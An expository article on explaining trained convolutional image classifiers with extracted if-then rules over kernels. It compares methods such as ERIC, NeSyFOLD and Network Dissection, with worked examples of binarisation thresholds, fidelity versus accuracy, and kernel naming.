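# Explaining a trained convolutional network with extracted rules, or training one whose kernels already have meaning

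## What kernels do and the two ways to make them explain a decision

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a machine-learning model that assigns an image a class, such as "street" or "forest road". No programmer writes the criteria. Instead, training adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network's outputs match the labels on a large collection of example images. The finished weights come with no explanation of what they mean, so a person who has to justify a classification or approve the network for use needs something more readable. One candidate is a set of if-then rules whose conditions refer to the network's pattern detectors, called kernels. Researchers get such rules either by extracting them from an already trained network or by designing or training a network so that each kernel stands for something a person can name.

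### From pixels to a class

A kernel, also called a filter, is a small grid of weights. The network slides it over the image, multiplies the weights by the values underneath at each position, adds up the products and sets any negative total to zero. The results form a new grid, the kernel's feature map, in which high numbers mark where the image matches the kernel's pattern. For example, a 3×3 kernel with 1s in its left column, 0s in the middle and −1s on the right detects one kind of vertical edge. On an evenly lit wall the products cancel and the feature map stays at zero, but the totals are large where a bright wall meets a dark doorway to its right. A real network learns its weights during training.

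Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, described the network now usually called VGG16. It passes a 224×224 colour image through 13 convolutional layers of 3×3 kernels, with 64 kernels in the first layer and 512 in the last. From the second layer on, each kernel works on the feature maps of the layer below, with a separate 3×3 grid of weights for each map. A kernel in the last convolutional layer therefore has 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 weights and detects combinations of the patterns found by the layer below. The network also has five pooling layers among the convolutional ones. Each keeps only the largest number in every 2×2 block, which halves the height and width of the maps and makes exact position matter less. Kernels in later layers also cover a larger area of the image. Two 3×3 layers in a row span 5×5 pixels, three span 7×7,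 and pooling widens the area much further, so late kernels can respond to something as large as a car or a tree.

The last pooling layer outputs 512 maps of 7×7, or 25,088 numbers, which three dense layers turn into a class. Each unit in a dense layer takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before. The first two layers have 4,096 units each, and the third has one per class, 1,000 in the original version. The softmax then converts the third layer's outputs into positive shares that add up to one, and the largest share gives the class. About 103 million of VGG16's 138 million weights lead into the first dense layer, so the step that combines the evidence from the 512 kernels has by far the most weights to make sense of.

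### Why kernels became candidates for symbols

Many kernels in the late layers correspond to something with a name, although nothing in this procedure forces them to. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, after training a CNN on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of place. The network was shallower than VGG16 and had 256 kernels in its last convolutional layer. The labels named only the place, such as "bedroom", and never the objects in it, such as "bed".

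To find out which part of a photograph a kernel responded to, the team covered one 11×11-pixel patch at a time, at about 5,000 positions, and recorded how much each patch changed the response. The area that mattered to a late kernel was about 72 pixels wide on average, compared with a theoretical 195. The team then cut out those areas from the 60 images that activated each kernel most strongly and asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit it. For around 60% of the kernels in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme. The themes were mostly colours and simple lines in the early layers and objects in the late layers, including 15 kernels for buildings, 9 for people and 6 for different types of lamp.

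Objects seem to get more kernels when they are more useful for recognizing the scene. The number of kernels that detected an object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the best clue to the type of scene, but only at 0.54 with how often it appeared. When Zhou and colleagues reduced bedroom photographs to the few segments the network needed to classify them correctly, the bed remained in 87% of cases.

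This is good evidence that object detectors can arise without object labels, but weaker support for treating every kernel as a word. Of the 256 kernels, 115 did not detect objects. The workers also saw only the images with the strongest responses, whereas a rule requires a kernel to mean the same thing on every image where it counts as active. Training on scenes also favours object detectors, since a scene more or less consists of its objects. The same architecture, trained on photographs of single objects, developed fewer object detectors and more detectors of object parts.

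Still, the finding gave rule extraction units from which to build rules. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini et al., 2024) distinguishes local representations, where each number has a clear meaning of its own, from distributed ones, where a number means almost nothing without its neighbours. Pixels are distributed in this sense, so a rule about the brightness of a single pixel is no help as an explanation. If a late kernel's response is closer to local, "kernel k is active" can serve as an atom, a basic unit of logic that is true or false of an image once someone has set a threshold for the response. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has only 512 such atoms, compared with the 150,528 numbers in the input image.

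Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, extracted rules of this kind from a VGG16 that they had trained to tell desert roads, forest roads and streets apart. One of them, with their labels for the kernels filled in, reads:

Crowd ∧ ¬Grass → street

Under this rule, the class is "street" if the crowd kernel is active and the grass kernel is not. Each of the two conditions is an antecedent, meaning an atom or its negation. The rule is a reasonable description of a network that has only three classes to choose from, though it would be absurd as a definition of a street.

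### Leaving the network alone, or changing it

ERIC is a post-hoc method that takes a trained network, converts each kernel's response to true or false, and fits rules to the result. Townsend and colleagues distinguish it from two approaches that try to produce semantically meaningful kernels, which respond consistently to one thing a person can recognise and name. The first changes the architecture. Their example is a network by Chen and colleagues with a special layer of prototypes, which allows explanations such as "wing and beak, therefore bird". The second keeps an ordinary architecture and changes the training. Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning*, describe a version that adds a penalty for each kernel in the late layers, which pushes the kernel towards a single object part without requiring part labels.

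Most authors group the last two under one name. "Interpretable by design" is common, and Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, list "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and several more as synonyms. But the distinction between architecture and training matters in practice. Townsend and colleagues expected ERIC to work on networks with specially trained weights, because those networks use standard layers, but it was not yet compatible with specially designed architectures.

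Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that a post-hoc explanation is produced separately from the prediction and so may not reflect how the network reached it. They also warn that built-in interpretability can restrict what a network is able to learn and reduce its predictive performance. Townsend and colleagues add that a constrained network may be less useful for discovering something new, because training searches a narrower space. A hospital that already runs a CNN and wants to know why it flagged a scan needs a post-hoc explanation, because a second, more readable network would not explain the first one's decision.

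### Rules from the inside or from the outside

*Survey and Critique of Techniques for Extracting Rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) sorted rule-extraction methods by how much of the network's internal structure they examine, long before anyone applied such methods to CNNs.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and relate its inputs directly to its outputs. The classic example is TREPAN, from Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), which queries the network and grows a decision tree from the classes it returns. This works when the inputs already mean something, such as a patient's age or blood pressure, but on raw images it produces rules about pixels.

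Decompositional methods derive rules for individual units inside the network and then combine them. The early SUBSET algorithm looked for every combination of incoming connections strong enough to switch a unit on. Duch's notes *Understanding the data* point out that the number of combinations doubles with every additional input. A single unit fed by 512 true-or-false kernels would have 2⁵¹² combinations, or roughly 10¹⁵⁴. Any decompositional method for a network like VGG16 therefore has to cut the search down drastically.

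Eclectic methods combine decompositional and pedagogical extraction. DEDEC uses the weights to rank the inputs by importance, then learns rules from examples using only the important inputs. Townsend and colleagues describe ERIC as mostly decompositional, because its rules are about kernels, and partly pedagogical, because it does not examine the layers below them. The 1995 list of ways extraction methods differ already included specialised training, so the idea of training a network to be easier to explain is about as old as the field.

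Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation accounts for one classification, as when a heatmap marks the regions of a photograph that counted most towards "street". A global explanation describes the whole model. A rule set is global, but it also provides local explanations, since the rule that applied to an image explains how that image was classified.

### Accuracy, fidelity and size

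A rule set assigns classes to images just as the network does, which gives two ways to score it. Accuracy is the share of images to which the rules give the correct class. Fidelity is the share on which the rules and the network give the same class, right or wrong. Zhi-Hua Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, who is not the Zhou of the scene study, writes them as

accuracy = 1 − Prob[ f_R(x) ≠ h(x) ]

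fidelity = 1 − Prob[ f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x) ]

where f_R(x) is the class from the rules, f_N(x) the class from the network, and h(x) the true class of image x.

The two can differ greatly. Suppose a network trained to tell streets from forest roads has mistakenly learned to assign "street" whenever there are cars in the picture. We compare two rule sets on ten test images, five of each class. The tree rules assign "forest" if a tree kernel is active and "street" otherwise. The car rules assign "street" if a car kernel is active and "forest" otherwise.

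| Images | What they show | True class | Network | Tree rules | Car rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | street with cars | street | street | street | street |
| 3, 4, 5 | street without cars | street | forest | street | forest |
| 6, 7, 8 | forest road with parked cars | forest | street | forest | street |
| 9 | forest road with a car-shaped boulder | forest | forest | forest | street |
| 10 | forest road with few trees | forest | forest | street | forest |

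The tree rules are right on every image except number 10, so their accuracy is 90%. They agree with the network only on images 1, 2 and 9, so their fidelity is 30%. Fitting rules to the true labels instead of the network's outputs could easily produce rules like these. Although they classify the images decently, they are a terrible explanation of the network, because anyone who read them would conclude that it relies on trees.

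The car rules have the opposite scores. Their fidelity is 90%, because they match the network on every image except number 9. In that image, the boulder pushes the car kernel's response just over its threshold, which changes the rules' answer. The network uses the strength of the response, not just whether it passes the threshold, so it still answers "forest". The rules' accuracy is 30%, because they are right only on images 1, 2 and 10. They are useless as a classifier, but they show that the network relies on the car kernel when it shouldn't.

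Both examples depend on a poor network; this one is right on four images out of ten. Write a_N for the network's accuracy and a_R for that of the rules. Then

a_N + a_R − 1 ≤ fidelity ≤ 1 − |a_N − a_R|

The lower limit holds because the network and the rules must both be right on at least a share a_N + a_R − 1 of the images, and they agree wherever both are right. The upper limit holds because they disagree on every image that only one of them gets right. With a network at 95% and rules at 90%, fidelity cannot fall below 85%. But fidelity is an average, so a high value can hide the cases that matter. If a network is right on 90% of images and its rules are right on all of them, fidelity is 90%, yet the rules reproduce none of the network's mistakes.

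When a network misclassifies an image, the extracted rules can either copy the error and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Zhi-Hua Zhou concludes from this that people had confused two goals. He argues that fidelity should be ignored when the goal is a readable classifier and the network is only a tool for finding one, and that accuracy should be ignored when the goal is to understand the network. In the second case, he is even wary of rules that beat the network, since they cannot show how it works. Explaining a decision that a network has actually made falls under the second goal, yet many papers lead with accuracy.

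The third number usually reported is rule-set size, the total number of antecedents across all rules. The rule set for desert roads, forest roads and streets had 25 rules and a size of 127, or about five conditions per rule. In the ten-image example, both rule sets have a size of 2. The only reason for using this measure is that larger sets take longer to read, and Townsend and colleagues concede that there is no agreed way to quantify how explainable something is. Using size this way also assumes that the reader knows what each antecedent refers to.

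### Kernels with several meanings

That last assumption often fails. A polysemantic kernel responds to several unrelated things, so an antecedent built on it has no single meaning. For example, "kernel 88 is active" might mean a car in one image and a lake in the next. Early work on interpreting single units assumed that at least some of them respond to only one concept, but according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), later studies often found several. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) gives two possible causes. The network may encode a concept as a combination of kernels, or it may have learned more concepts than it has kernels and packed several into one. Milder mixtures are also common. Zhang and Zhu describe late kernels that respond to both the head and the tail of an animal. In *VisionLogic* (2025), a rule-based method for explaining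 image classifiers, a single rule condition covered a squirrel's tail and its paws, while in other cases several conditions covered the same concept. ERIC assumes one concept per kernel, though Townsend and colleagues acknowledge that the true relation may be many-to-many. High fidelity doesn't rule out the problem, because rules can reproduce a network's outputs perfectly with atoms that nobody can name. Post-hoc extraction has to work with whatever mixtures training produced. Designing or training for meaningful kernels is an attempt to prevent these mixtures, but somebody still has to check each kernel to see whether it succeeded.

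## Extracting rules from a network that is already trained

Post-hoc extraction begins by turning the feature maps of one layer into a table of true and false values, usually with one row per training image and one column per kernel. A rule-learning algorithm then finds combinations of active and inactive kernels that predict the class, and a simplification step shortens the resulting rules. ERIC follows these steps, and *NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) follows them with a different norm, threshold and rule learner.

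### Turning feature maps into true and false

The rules are usually extracted from the last convolutional layer. Its kernels are the most likely to detect whole objects, and only the dense layers come after it, so the rules have to replace only those. For VGG16, the table has 512 columns, one for each kernel in that layer.

The methods reduce each feature map to a single number, its activation norm, but they compute it differently. ERIC uses the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in the map. *Elite BackProp* (Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, 2021) is mainly about a training method, but it tests the method by extracting decision trees, and also extracts trees from ordinary networks for comparison. It uses the average of the absolute values, which is the L1 norm divided by the number of cells, so it ranks a kernel's images in the same order. NeSyFOLD uses the L2 norm, the square root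 of the sum of the squares, which can change the order. Suppose a kernel produces a 2×2 map with a 2 in every cell for one image, and a map with one 6 and three zeros for another. The L1 norms are 8 and 6, but the L2 norms are 4 and 6. NeSyFOLD therefore gives a strong response in one spot more weight, relative to a weak response across the whole image, than ERIC does. This probably suits a kernel for traffic signs better than a kernel for sand.

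Binarisation, which some papers call quantisation, compares the norm with a threshold. Each method calculates the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of the norms. For example, if a kernel's norms on five training images are 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9, the mean is 5 and the standard deviation is √6, or about 2.45.

| Method | Threshold | Value here | Norms that count as active |
|---|---|---|---|
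| ERIC | mean | 5 | 6, 9 |
| Decision tree in *Elite BackProp* | mean + standard deviation | about 7.4 | 9 |
| NeSyFOLD | 0.6 × mean + 0.7 × standard deviation | about 4.7 | 5, 6, 9 |

The same kernel is active on two images, one image or three, depending on the method. Under ERIC, it is inactive on the image with a norm of exactly 5 because a norm has to exceed the threshold. NeSyFOLD's threshold is the lowest here, but it rises above the mean when the standard deviation is more than four sevenths of the mean. It is therefore above the mean for kernels that respond strongly to a few images and below it for kernels that respond about equally to all images. Users can change the values 0.6 and 0.7.

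None of these thresholds depends on the classes or on whether the kernel's object is in the picture. "Kernel k is active" means only that the kernel's response is strong compared with its responses to the training images. If every training photograph contained trees, the norms of the tree kernel would still vary around their mean, so ERIC's threshold would make the kernel inactive on many of the images. In a rule from this network, "¬Tree" would mean "less tree than usual", not "no tree", and a reader couldn't tell this from the rule alone.

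The procedure also discards a lot of information. VGG16's dense layers use 25,088 numbers per image, which include where each kernel responded. Taking norms reduces these to 512 numbers with no positions, and binarisation reduces those to 512 true-or-false values. In ERIC's version of the example, norms of 6 and 9 get the same value, while 5 and 6 get different ones. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025) attributes the loss to ordinary training not preparing kernels for binarisation.

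### Rules from a decision tree

The rule learner needs the table and a class for each row. If the aim is to explain the network, the classes should be the network's own outputs, which Kasioumis and colleagues used.

Suppose a network classifies 40 of 100 images as "street" and the other 60 as "forest road". The building kernel is active on all 40 streets, and also on 10 of the forest roads because they have log cabins beside them. A separate cabin kernel is active only on those 10 images.

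A decision tree splits the images by one kernel at a time, and at each step it uses the kernel that separates the classes best. Kasioumis and colleagues measure the separation with entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of each class in a group. It is 0 for a group with only one class and 1 for an even mix of two. Our 100 images start with an entropy of 0.97. Splitting them by the building kernel leaves an average of 0.36, and splitting them by the cabin kernel leaves 0.89, so the building kernel goes first. The cabin kernel then sorts out the 50 images with an active building kernel. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom becomes a rule:

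Building ∧ ¬Cabin → street

Building ∧ Cabin → forest road

¬Building → forest road

The rule-set size is 5. Negated antecedents appear because every split has a branch for images on which the kernel is inactive. They are often necessary, as with the cabin here, but they make the rules harder to picture.

ERIC uses an algorithm of this type. Townsend and colleagues control the size of the tree with a depth limit, d, and a stopping parameter, α, which can end a branch before it reaches that depth. The tree then gives at most 2ᵈ rules, each with at most d antecedents. With d = 1, the rules in our example would lose the cabin condition and misclassify the 10 forest roads with cabins.

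ERIC then merges rules. If "Building ∧ Snow" and "Building ∧ ¬Snow" both lead to "street", the snow kernel makes no difference, so "Building → street" can replace both. A tree produces such pairs when a split makes one branch purer without changing the most common class in either. Kasioumis and colleagues use cost-complexity pruning instead, which removes branches that improve the fit too little to justify their extra leaves.

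### Default rules with exceptions

NeSyFOLD replaces the tree with FOLD-SE-M, the multi-class version of an algorithm that Wang and Gupta (2022), in *FOLD-SE*, designed for ordinary tables of data. It learns general rules that hold by default, along with their exceptions. Their standard example has two lines:

flies(X) :- bird(X), not abnormal(X).

abnormal(X) :- penguin(X).

The symbol ":-" means "if". X flies if X is a bird and is not abnormal. Penguins are abnormal. The "not" is negation as failure, which treats a statement as false unless some rule proves it, so a bird flies unless it can be proved abnormal. Exceptions can also have exceptions, and Wang and Gupta give the made-up example of a super-penguin, which can fly.

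To learn a rule for "street" in our example, the algorithm starts with a rule that covers all 100 images and adds one antecedent at a time. It scores each candidate using four counts. The rule with that antecedent covers tp streets and fp forest roads, and leaves out fn streets and tn forest roads. Wang and Gupta give this formula for the impurity of the split:

tp × fp / (tp + fp)² + tn × fn / (tn + fn)²

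A perfect split scores 0. For "building active", the counts are tp = 40, fp = 10, fn = 0 and tn = 50, which gives 0.16. For "cabin inactive", they are 40, 50, 0 and 10, which gives 0.25, so the algorithm chooses the building kernel. The scores in Wang and Gupta's worked example do not follow from this formula. They match −(√(tp × fp) + √(tn × fn)) / n, where n is the number of examples. Both formulas lead to the building kernel here, but someone who reimplements the algorithm from the printed formula may get different rules on other data.

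The rule "street if building" still covers 10 forest roads. A tree would keep splitting. FOLD-SE stops adding antecedents to the rule once the wrongly covered examples are at most a set fraction of the correctly covered ones. This setting is called ratio, and its default is 0.5. Since 10 is less than half of 40, the algorithm now swaps the two groups and learns a rule that covers the 10 forest roads and avoids the 40 streets. "Cabin active" does this perfectly:

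street(X) :- building(X), not ab1(X).

ab1(X) :- cabin(X).

With only two classes, any image that the street rule does not cover is a forest road. The rule set has a size of 3, compared with 5 for the tree.

A second setting, tail, discards rules that cover too few training examples. Wang and Gupta use census data to show why this helps. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. An earlier version of their algorithm, which lacked this setting, produced nine rules. The first two covered 3,428 and 1,999 people in the test data, and the other seven covered three people in total. FOLD-SE produced two rules with five antecedents and had the same 84% accuracy. Across 19 tables of this kind, FOLD-SE averaged 9.2 antecedents and 88% accuracy, while the older rule learner RIPPER averaged 82.8 antecedents and 81% accuracy.

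Wang and Gupta emphasise that the rule set stays small however large the table gets. Kernels are a harder case because a scene class may depend on dozens of them, each providing a little evidence, whereas the columns of the census table already have a meaning and a fairly direct connection to income. The same family of algorithms produced a rule set with more than 400 antecedents for 43 classes of traffic sign.

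Comparing rule-set sizes also slightly favors FOLD-SE-M. With several classes, its output is an ordered list in which the first rule that applies determines the class. Suppose a list has four rules, each of which assigns a class if its kernel is active, and a default class for images that match none of them. This list has four antecedents. Written as separate tree rules, the same classifier has 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 14, because each rule must repeat that the earlier kernels were inactive. Someone reading the fourth rule of the ordered list still has to remember that the first three kernels were inactive, so the shorter list is not necessarily easier to understand.

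### Classifying a new image

A new image first goes through the convolutional layers. For each kernel in the rules, the system computes the norm of the feature map and compares it with the threshold from the training images. The threshold stays fixed because it is calculated from a mean and standard deviation across many images. Each comparison gives a true or false value, and these values determine which rule applies. NeSyFOLD can also print a justification with s(CASP), a program that traces the conditions and exceptions behind a result. The raw rules refer to kernels by number, as in "class 2 if kernel 54 is active and kernel 3 is not", so people or a labelling algorithm must name the kernels.

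Padalkar and colleagues present the convolutional layers plus the rules as a new classifier to use in place of the CNN. The rules explain every decision of this classifier exactly, because they determine the decision, but the classifier may be less accurate than the CNN. If the original CNN stays in use, the rules can explain its decisions only when both predict the same class.

### How much the rules lose

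Townsend and colleagues tested ERIC on five kinds of road scene: desert road, driveway, forest road, highway and street. They trained a VGG16 on each of the ten possible combinations of three classes and extracted rules from each network. On validation images, which are separate from the training images, the rules were on average 9.87 percentage points less accurate than the network they were extracted from.

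The loss of accuracy varied widely between networks. The rules lost only 0.1 points for desert road, forest road and highway, but 20.8 points for driveway, forest road and street. All ten networks had the same architecture and number of classes, so the average is a poor guide to the loss for any particular network. A small loss of accuracy also doesn't guarantee high fidelity.

Kasioumis and colleagues directly report fidelity, the share of images on which their tree agreed with the network. For an ordinarily trained VGG16 with three road classes, fidelity was 82%, while the network's accuracy was 87% and the tree's was 79%. They repeated this with six animal classes from Pascal VOC, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network was almost as accurate as before, at 86%, but fidelity fell to 58%, even though the tree had 63 rules over 54 kernels. The animal network had more classes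 and only about a third as many training images, so it is hard to know which caused the drop.

Padalkar and colleagues compared NeSyFOLD with ERIC on seven data sets, six of scenes from the Places collection and one of German traffic signs. The table leaves out their results for specially trained networks.

| Classes | CNN accuracy | ERIC accuracy | NeSyFOLD accuracy | ERIC fidelity | NeSyFOLD fidelity | ERIC size | NeSyFOLD size |
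|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom, bedroom | 97% | 89% | 92% | 89% | 93% | 52 | 28 |
| Bathroom, bedroom, kitchen | 94% | 81% | 84% | 82% | 85% | 118 | 49 |
| Desert road, forest road, street | 96% | 90% | 92% | not reported | 94% | 127 | 26 |
| Desert road, driveway, highway | 89% | 75% | 79% | not reported | 83% | 176 | 60 |
| Five types of room | 85% | 63% | 64% | 65% | 67% | 171 | 131 |
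| Ten types of room | 70% | 36% | 42% | 39% | 46% | 208 | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% | 75% | 73% | 75% | 626 | 418 |

NeSyFOLD has higher accuracy and smaller rule sets than ERIC on all seven data sets, but the comparison isn't quite direct. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues copied its figures from the papers about it and ran NeSyFOLD on networks they had trained themselves with a similar set-up. Some of the gaps in the results are small enough that differences between the networks could explain them. On five types of room, for example, NeSyFOLD's accuracy was 64%, with a standard deviation of 3 points over five runs, and ERIC's was 63%. The reported averages for fidelity, 78% for NeSyFOLD and 70% for ERIC, are also not comparable, because ERIC's leaves out the two data sets for which it had no figure. On the five data sets that both cover, NeSyFOLD averages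 73.2% and ERIC 69.6%, a lead of less than 4 points rather than 8.

The reduction in size is much larger, from an average of 211 antecedents to 120. But the number of different kernels in the rules hardly changes, averaging 71 for ERIC and 63 for NeSyFOLD. With two classes, NeSyFOLD uses more kernels than ERIC, 16 compared with 11. Much of the reduction therefore comes from repeating the same kernels less often, which exceptions and ordered lists help to do. A person who has to find out what each kernel means still has almost as much work. The comparison also changes the norm, the threshold and the rule learner all at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

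NeSyFOLD's rules are on average about 3 points more accurate than ERIC's and about 15 points less accurate than the CNN. The gap between the rules and the network widens with the number of classes. NeSyFOLD loses 5 points with two classes, between 4 and 10 with three, 21 with five and 28 with ten. Padalkar and colleagues explain that more kernels are needed to represent more classes, so binarisation loses more information.

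NeSyFOLD performs poorly on images of ten types of room. Its rules classify 42% of images correctly, compared with 70% for the CNN, and they agree with the CNN on only 46%. On more than half the images, the rules assign a different class from the CNN and so cannot explain its decision. This was also the only data set for which Padalkar and colleagues did not learn the rules from all the training images. Because the CNN was weak, they used only the 10% of images in each class on which it was most confident, roughly 400 out of 4,000. They don't report results for rules learned from the full set. Learning from clear examples may give cleaner rules, but the test images also include unclear ones.

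They suspect that the rooms, unlike traffic signs with their sharp edges, have too few distinct edges for the kernels to learn well. That may explain why the CNN itself does worse on rooms. It explains less convincingly what extraction loses, because the rules for traffic signs also fall 23 points short of their CNN. A more obvious problem is that the room classes include both "bedroom" and "hotel room", and both "office" and "home office". These pairs contain mostly the same objects, so a network has to tell them apart by finer differences, which a table of active and inactive kernels may not preserve.

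Because the traffic-sign CNN is right 98% of the time, fidelity and accuracy are almost the same for it. The limits from the previous section put the fidelity between 73% and 77%, and the reported value is 75%. Fidelity is more informative when the network makes many mistakes, as with the ten rooms, where the same limits are 12% and 72%.

### Following the network layer by layer

All these results come from rules that go directly from the last convolutional layer to the class. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that such rules often approximate the network's decision boundary (which inputs get which class) rather than its internal computation. The dense layers of VGG16 add up weighted evidence from every kernel at every position, but a tree of yes-or-no tests can reach the same answer without computing that sum.

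One response is to extract rules for more of the layers. ERIC can do this by explaining a kernel in the class rules with further rules over the kernels in the layer below. Townsend and colleagues found that as they chained more layers together, accuracy fell and the rule set grew exponentially. Their rules for desert road, forest road and street used 33 kernels and had 127 antecedents, or about 42 per class. If each of those kernels needed as many antecedents as a class did, one extra layer would add roughly 1,400. Errors also accumulate, because the class rules now depend on 33 approximations instead of 33 measured values.

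In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020) avoided accumulating errors by examining each layer separately. They used the network's actual values as the inputs to a layer and tried to describe each of its units with an M-of-N rule, which is true if at least M of its N antecedents are true. For example, "2 of {A, B, ¬C}" is true if A ∧ B, A ∧ ¬C or B ∧ ¬C is true. Such a rule resembles a unit in a network, which adds up evidence and responds if there is enough of it.

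Their thresholds do not come from a mean. For the unit they want to explain, they choose the value that best separates the network's output classes. For each of its inputs, they then choose the value that best predicts whether that unit is above its own threshold. An input with a negative weight gets a negated antecedent. Testing every combination of inputs would be impossible, so they rank the inputs by the size of their weights and consider only the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. For a unit with 128 inputs, this leaves about 8,000 rules to test. The best rule R has the lowest value of

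L(R) = E(R) + β × C(R)

where E(R) is the share of examples on which the rule and the unit disagree, and C(R) is the complexity of the rule. Complexity depends on how many antecedents the rule would have if someone wrote it out in full, which is M times the number of ways to choose M items from N. C(R) is the logarithm of this number, scaled so that the most complex rule possible scores 1. Raising β favours simpler rules. For one kernel in a network trained on pictures of clothing, the most accurate rule was a 5-of-13 rule, which would have 6,435 antecedents in full. A larger β gave a 3-of-4 rule with 12, and a still larger one gave a single antecedent with about five times the error of the 5-of-13 rule.

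Odense and d'Avila Garcez applied this to small CNNs with two convolutional layers, a dense layer and a softmax layer. In the internal layers, they often found no rule that was both compact and accurate. The dense layer was the worst, which they think is because many of its inputs matter too little individually to be included in a rule but have a large effect together. The softmax layer was much easier. With a moderate penalty on complexity, its rules agreed with the network 98.7% of the time for handwritten digits, 98.8% for clothing and 99.9% for faces. However, they could not find accurate softmax rules at any level of complexity for a network whose earlier layers they had trained as an autoencoder, to reconstruct the input instead of classifying it.

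The high percentages describe single output units. In a problem with ten equally common classes, each class is wrong for 90% of the images, so a rule that never applied would agree with its unit about 90% of the time. Where the search failed, it may have missed better rules, because it covers only M-of-N rules that use the inputs in order of weight. In Odense and d'Avila Garcez's comparison on small networks without convolutional layers, though, their search did only slightly worse than a more thorough one.

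The accurate, compact rules that Odense and d'Avila Garcez extracted are about units in the dense layer, and nobody knows what those units stand for. The kernels in the last convolutional layer are much easier to name, but they affect the class through the dense layer, where extraction had the least success. ERIC and NeSyFOLD bypass the dense layer by fitting rules directly to the kernels and the class. Their rules have readable atoms but poor fidelity when there are more than a few classes. Odense and d'Avila Garcez's evidence comes from networks much smaller than VGG16, but a larger dense layer would allow even more inputs to each have a small effect.

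Odense and d'Avila Garcez also tried their rules on 1,000 digit images that they had altered slightly to fool the network. The network misclassified all of them, while the rules classified 376 correctly. The researchers see the rules as a possible defence against such attacks. But as an explanation of the network, the rules are wrong on at least those 376 images, because they gave a different answer from the network.

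### Evolving rules to imitate a network

The more recent *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) evolves rule sets to match the network's outputs, without using its internal units. It starts with 100 random rule sets and runs for 200 generations. Rule sets that match the outputs more often are more likely to survive, and the algorithm combines and alters the survivors to make the next generation. In some runs, rule sets with fewer conditions were also more likely to survive.

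On breast cancer data, the reward for brevity cut the average number of conditions from between 39 and 73, depending on how much of the data was used for training, to between 1.5 and 2.5. Accuracy was generally about the same or slightly better. The method also works without the original training data, by feeding random inputs to the network and recording its outputs, though the resulting rules were usually less accurate.

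NeuroRule was tested only on small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, and on three medical tables whose columns already have names, so it doesn't change the conclusions about CNNs. Kodavanti and colleagues mention CNNs only as future work. They also measure the finished rules by their accuracy and never report fidelity, although the rules evolved to match the network. In one test on patients with unusual values, the rules were 91% accurate and the network 76%. They count this as a success, which it is for a classifier, but the rules and the network must have disagreed on at least 15% of those patients. An evolutionary search could presumably run on a table of binarised kernels too, where a reward for short rules would be just as useful, but it could not recover the information that binarisation had removed.

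## Naming kernels and separating those with several meanings

An extracted rule refers to kernels by number, so no one can understand it until the kernels have names. People can choose the names by looking at images, or an algorithm can choose them by comparing the kernels' feature maps with labelled objects. Either way, each name is a guess that needs testing. Some kernels respond to too many things for one name to fit.

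### Naming kernels by hand

Townsend and colleagues named ERIC's kernels by hand. For each kernel in the rules, they looked for what the 10 training images with the highest activation norms had in common. Rule extraction made this manageable because the rules for desert road, forest road and street used only 33 of the layer's 512 kernels.

Some kernels were easy to name. Several had only streets in their top images, but one seemed to respond to walls, another to cars and a third to crowds. Others responded mostly to deserts, but one responded more strongly to cliffs or mountains and another to bends in the road. None of these distinctions were in the training labels.

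Other kernels were harder to name. The researchers called one "grey" because some of its images had large grey areas. Another seemed to respond to something in the centre of the image, but the object there was a car in two images, a lake in another and planks of wood in another. No word fitted, so they called the kernel TreesMisc. They suggest that it may have picked up a regularity that people don't readily notice. It may instead have several unrelated meanings, and ten images are too few to tell which explanation is right.

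The name then appears in a rule:

¬TreeTrunk ∧ ¬TreeTops ∧ ¬TreesMisc ∧ Grass → desert

Townsend and colleagues paraphrase this as "if there is grass but no trees then it must be a desert". They treat TreesMisc as a tree detector, which its top images hardly support. "Grass" is also doubtful, because the only grass kernel they describe responded mostly to deserts with patches of grass. That would make the desert rule nearly circular and change the meaning of ERIC's street rule from "a crowd and no grass, so street" to "a crowd and no grassy desert, so street".

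The same desert rule misclassified a photograph of a forest road, as did the network. The photograph contains trees, but probably too few to activate the tree kernels. The explanation has three conditions that seem to mean "no trees," so it appears to contradict the photograph.

### Labels from segmentation masks

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the human inspector with a large set of images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to each object, part, material or colour. For each kernel, they chose a threshold that its response exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. The positions above it, enlarged to the size of the image, form the kernel's active region, A. They compared this with the labelled region of each concept, L, using intersection over union (IoU):

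IoU = |A ∩ L| / |A ∪ L|

The bars stand for the number of pixels, added up over all images. A kernel gets the name of the concept with the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size reach it if they share about 8% of their pixels.

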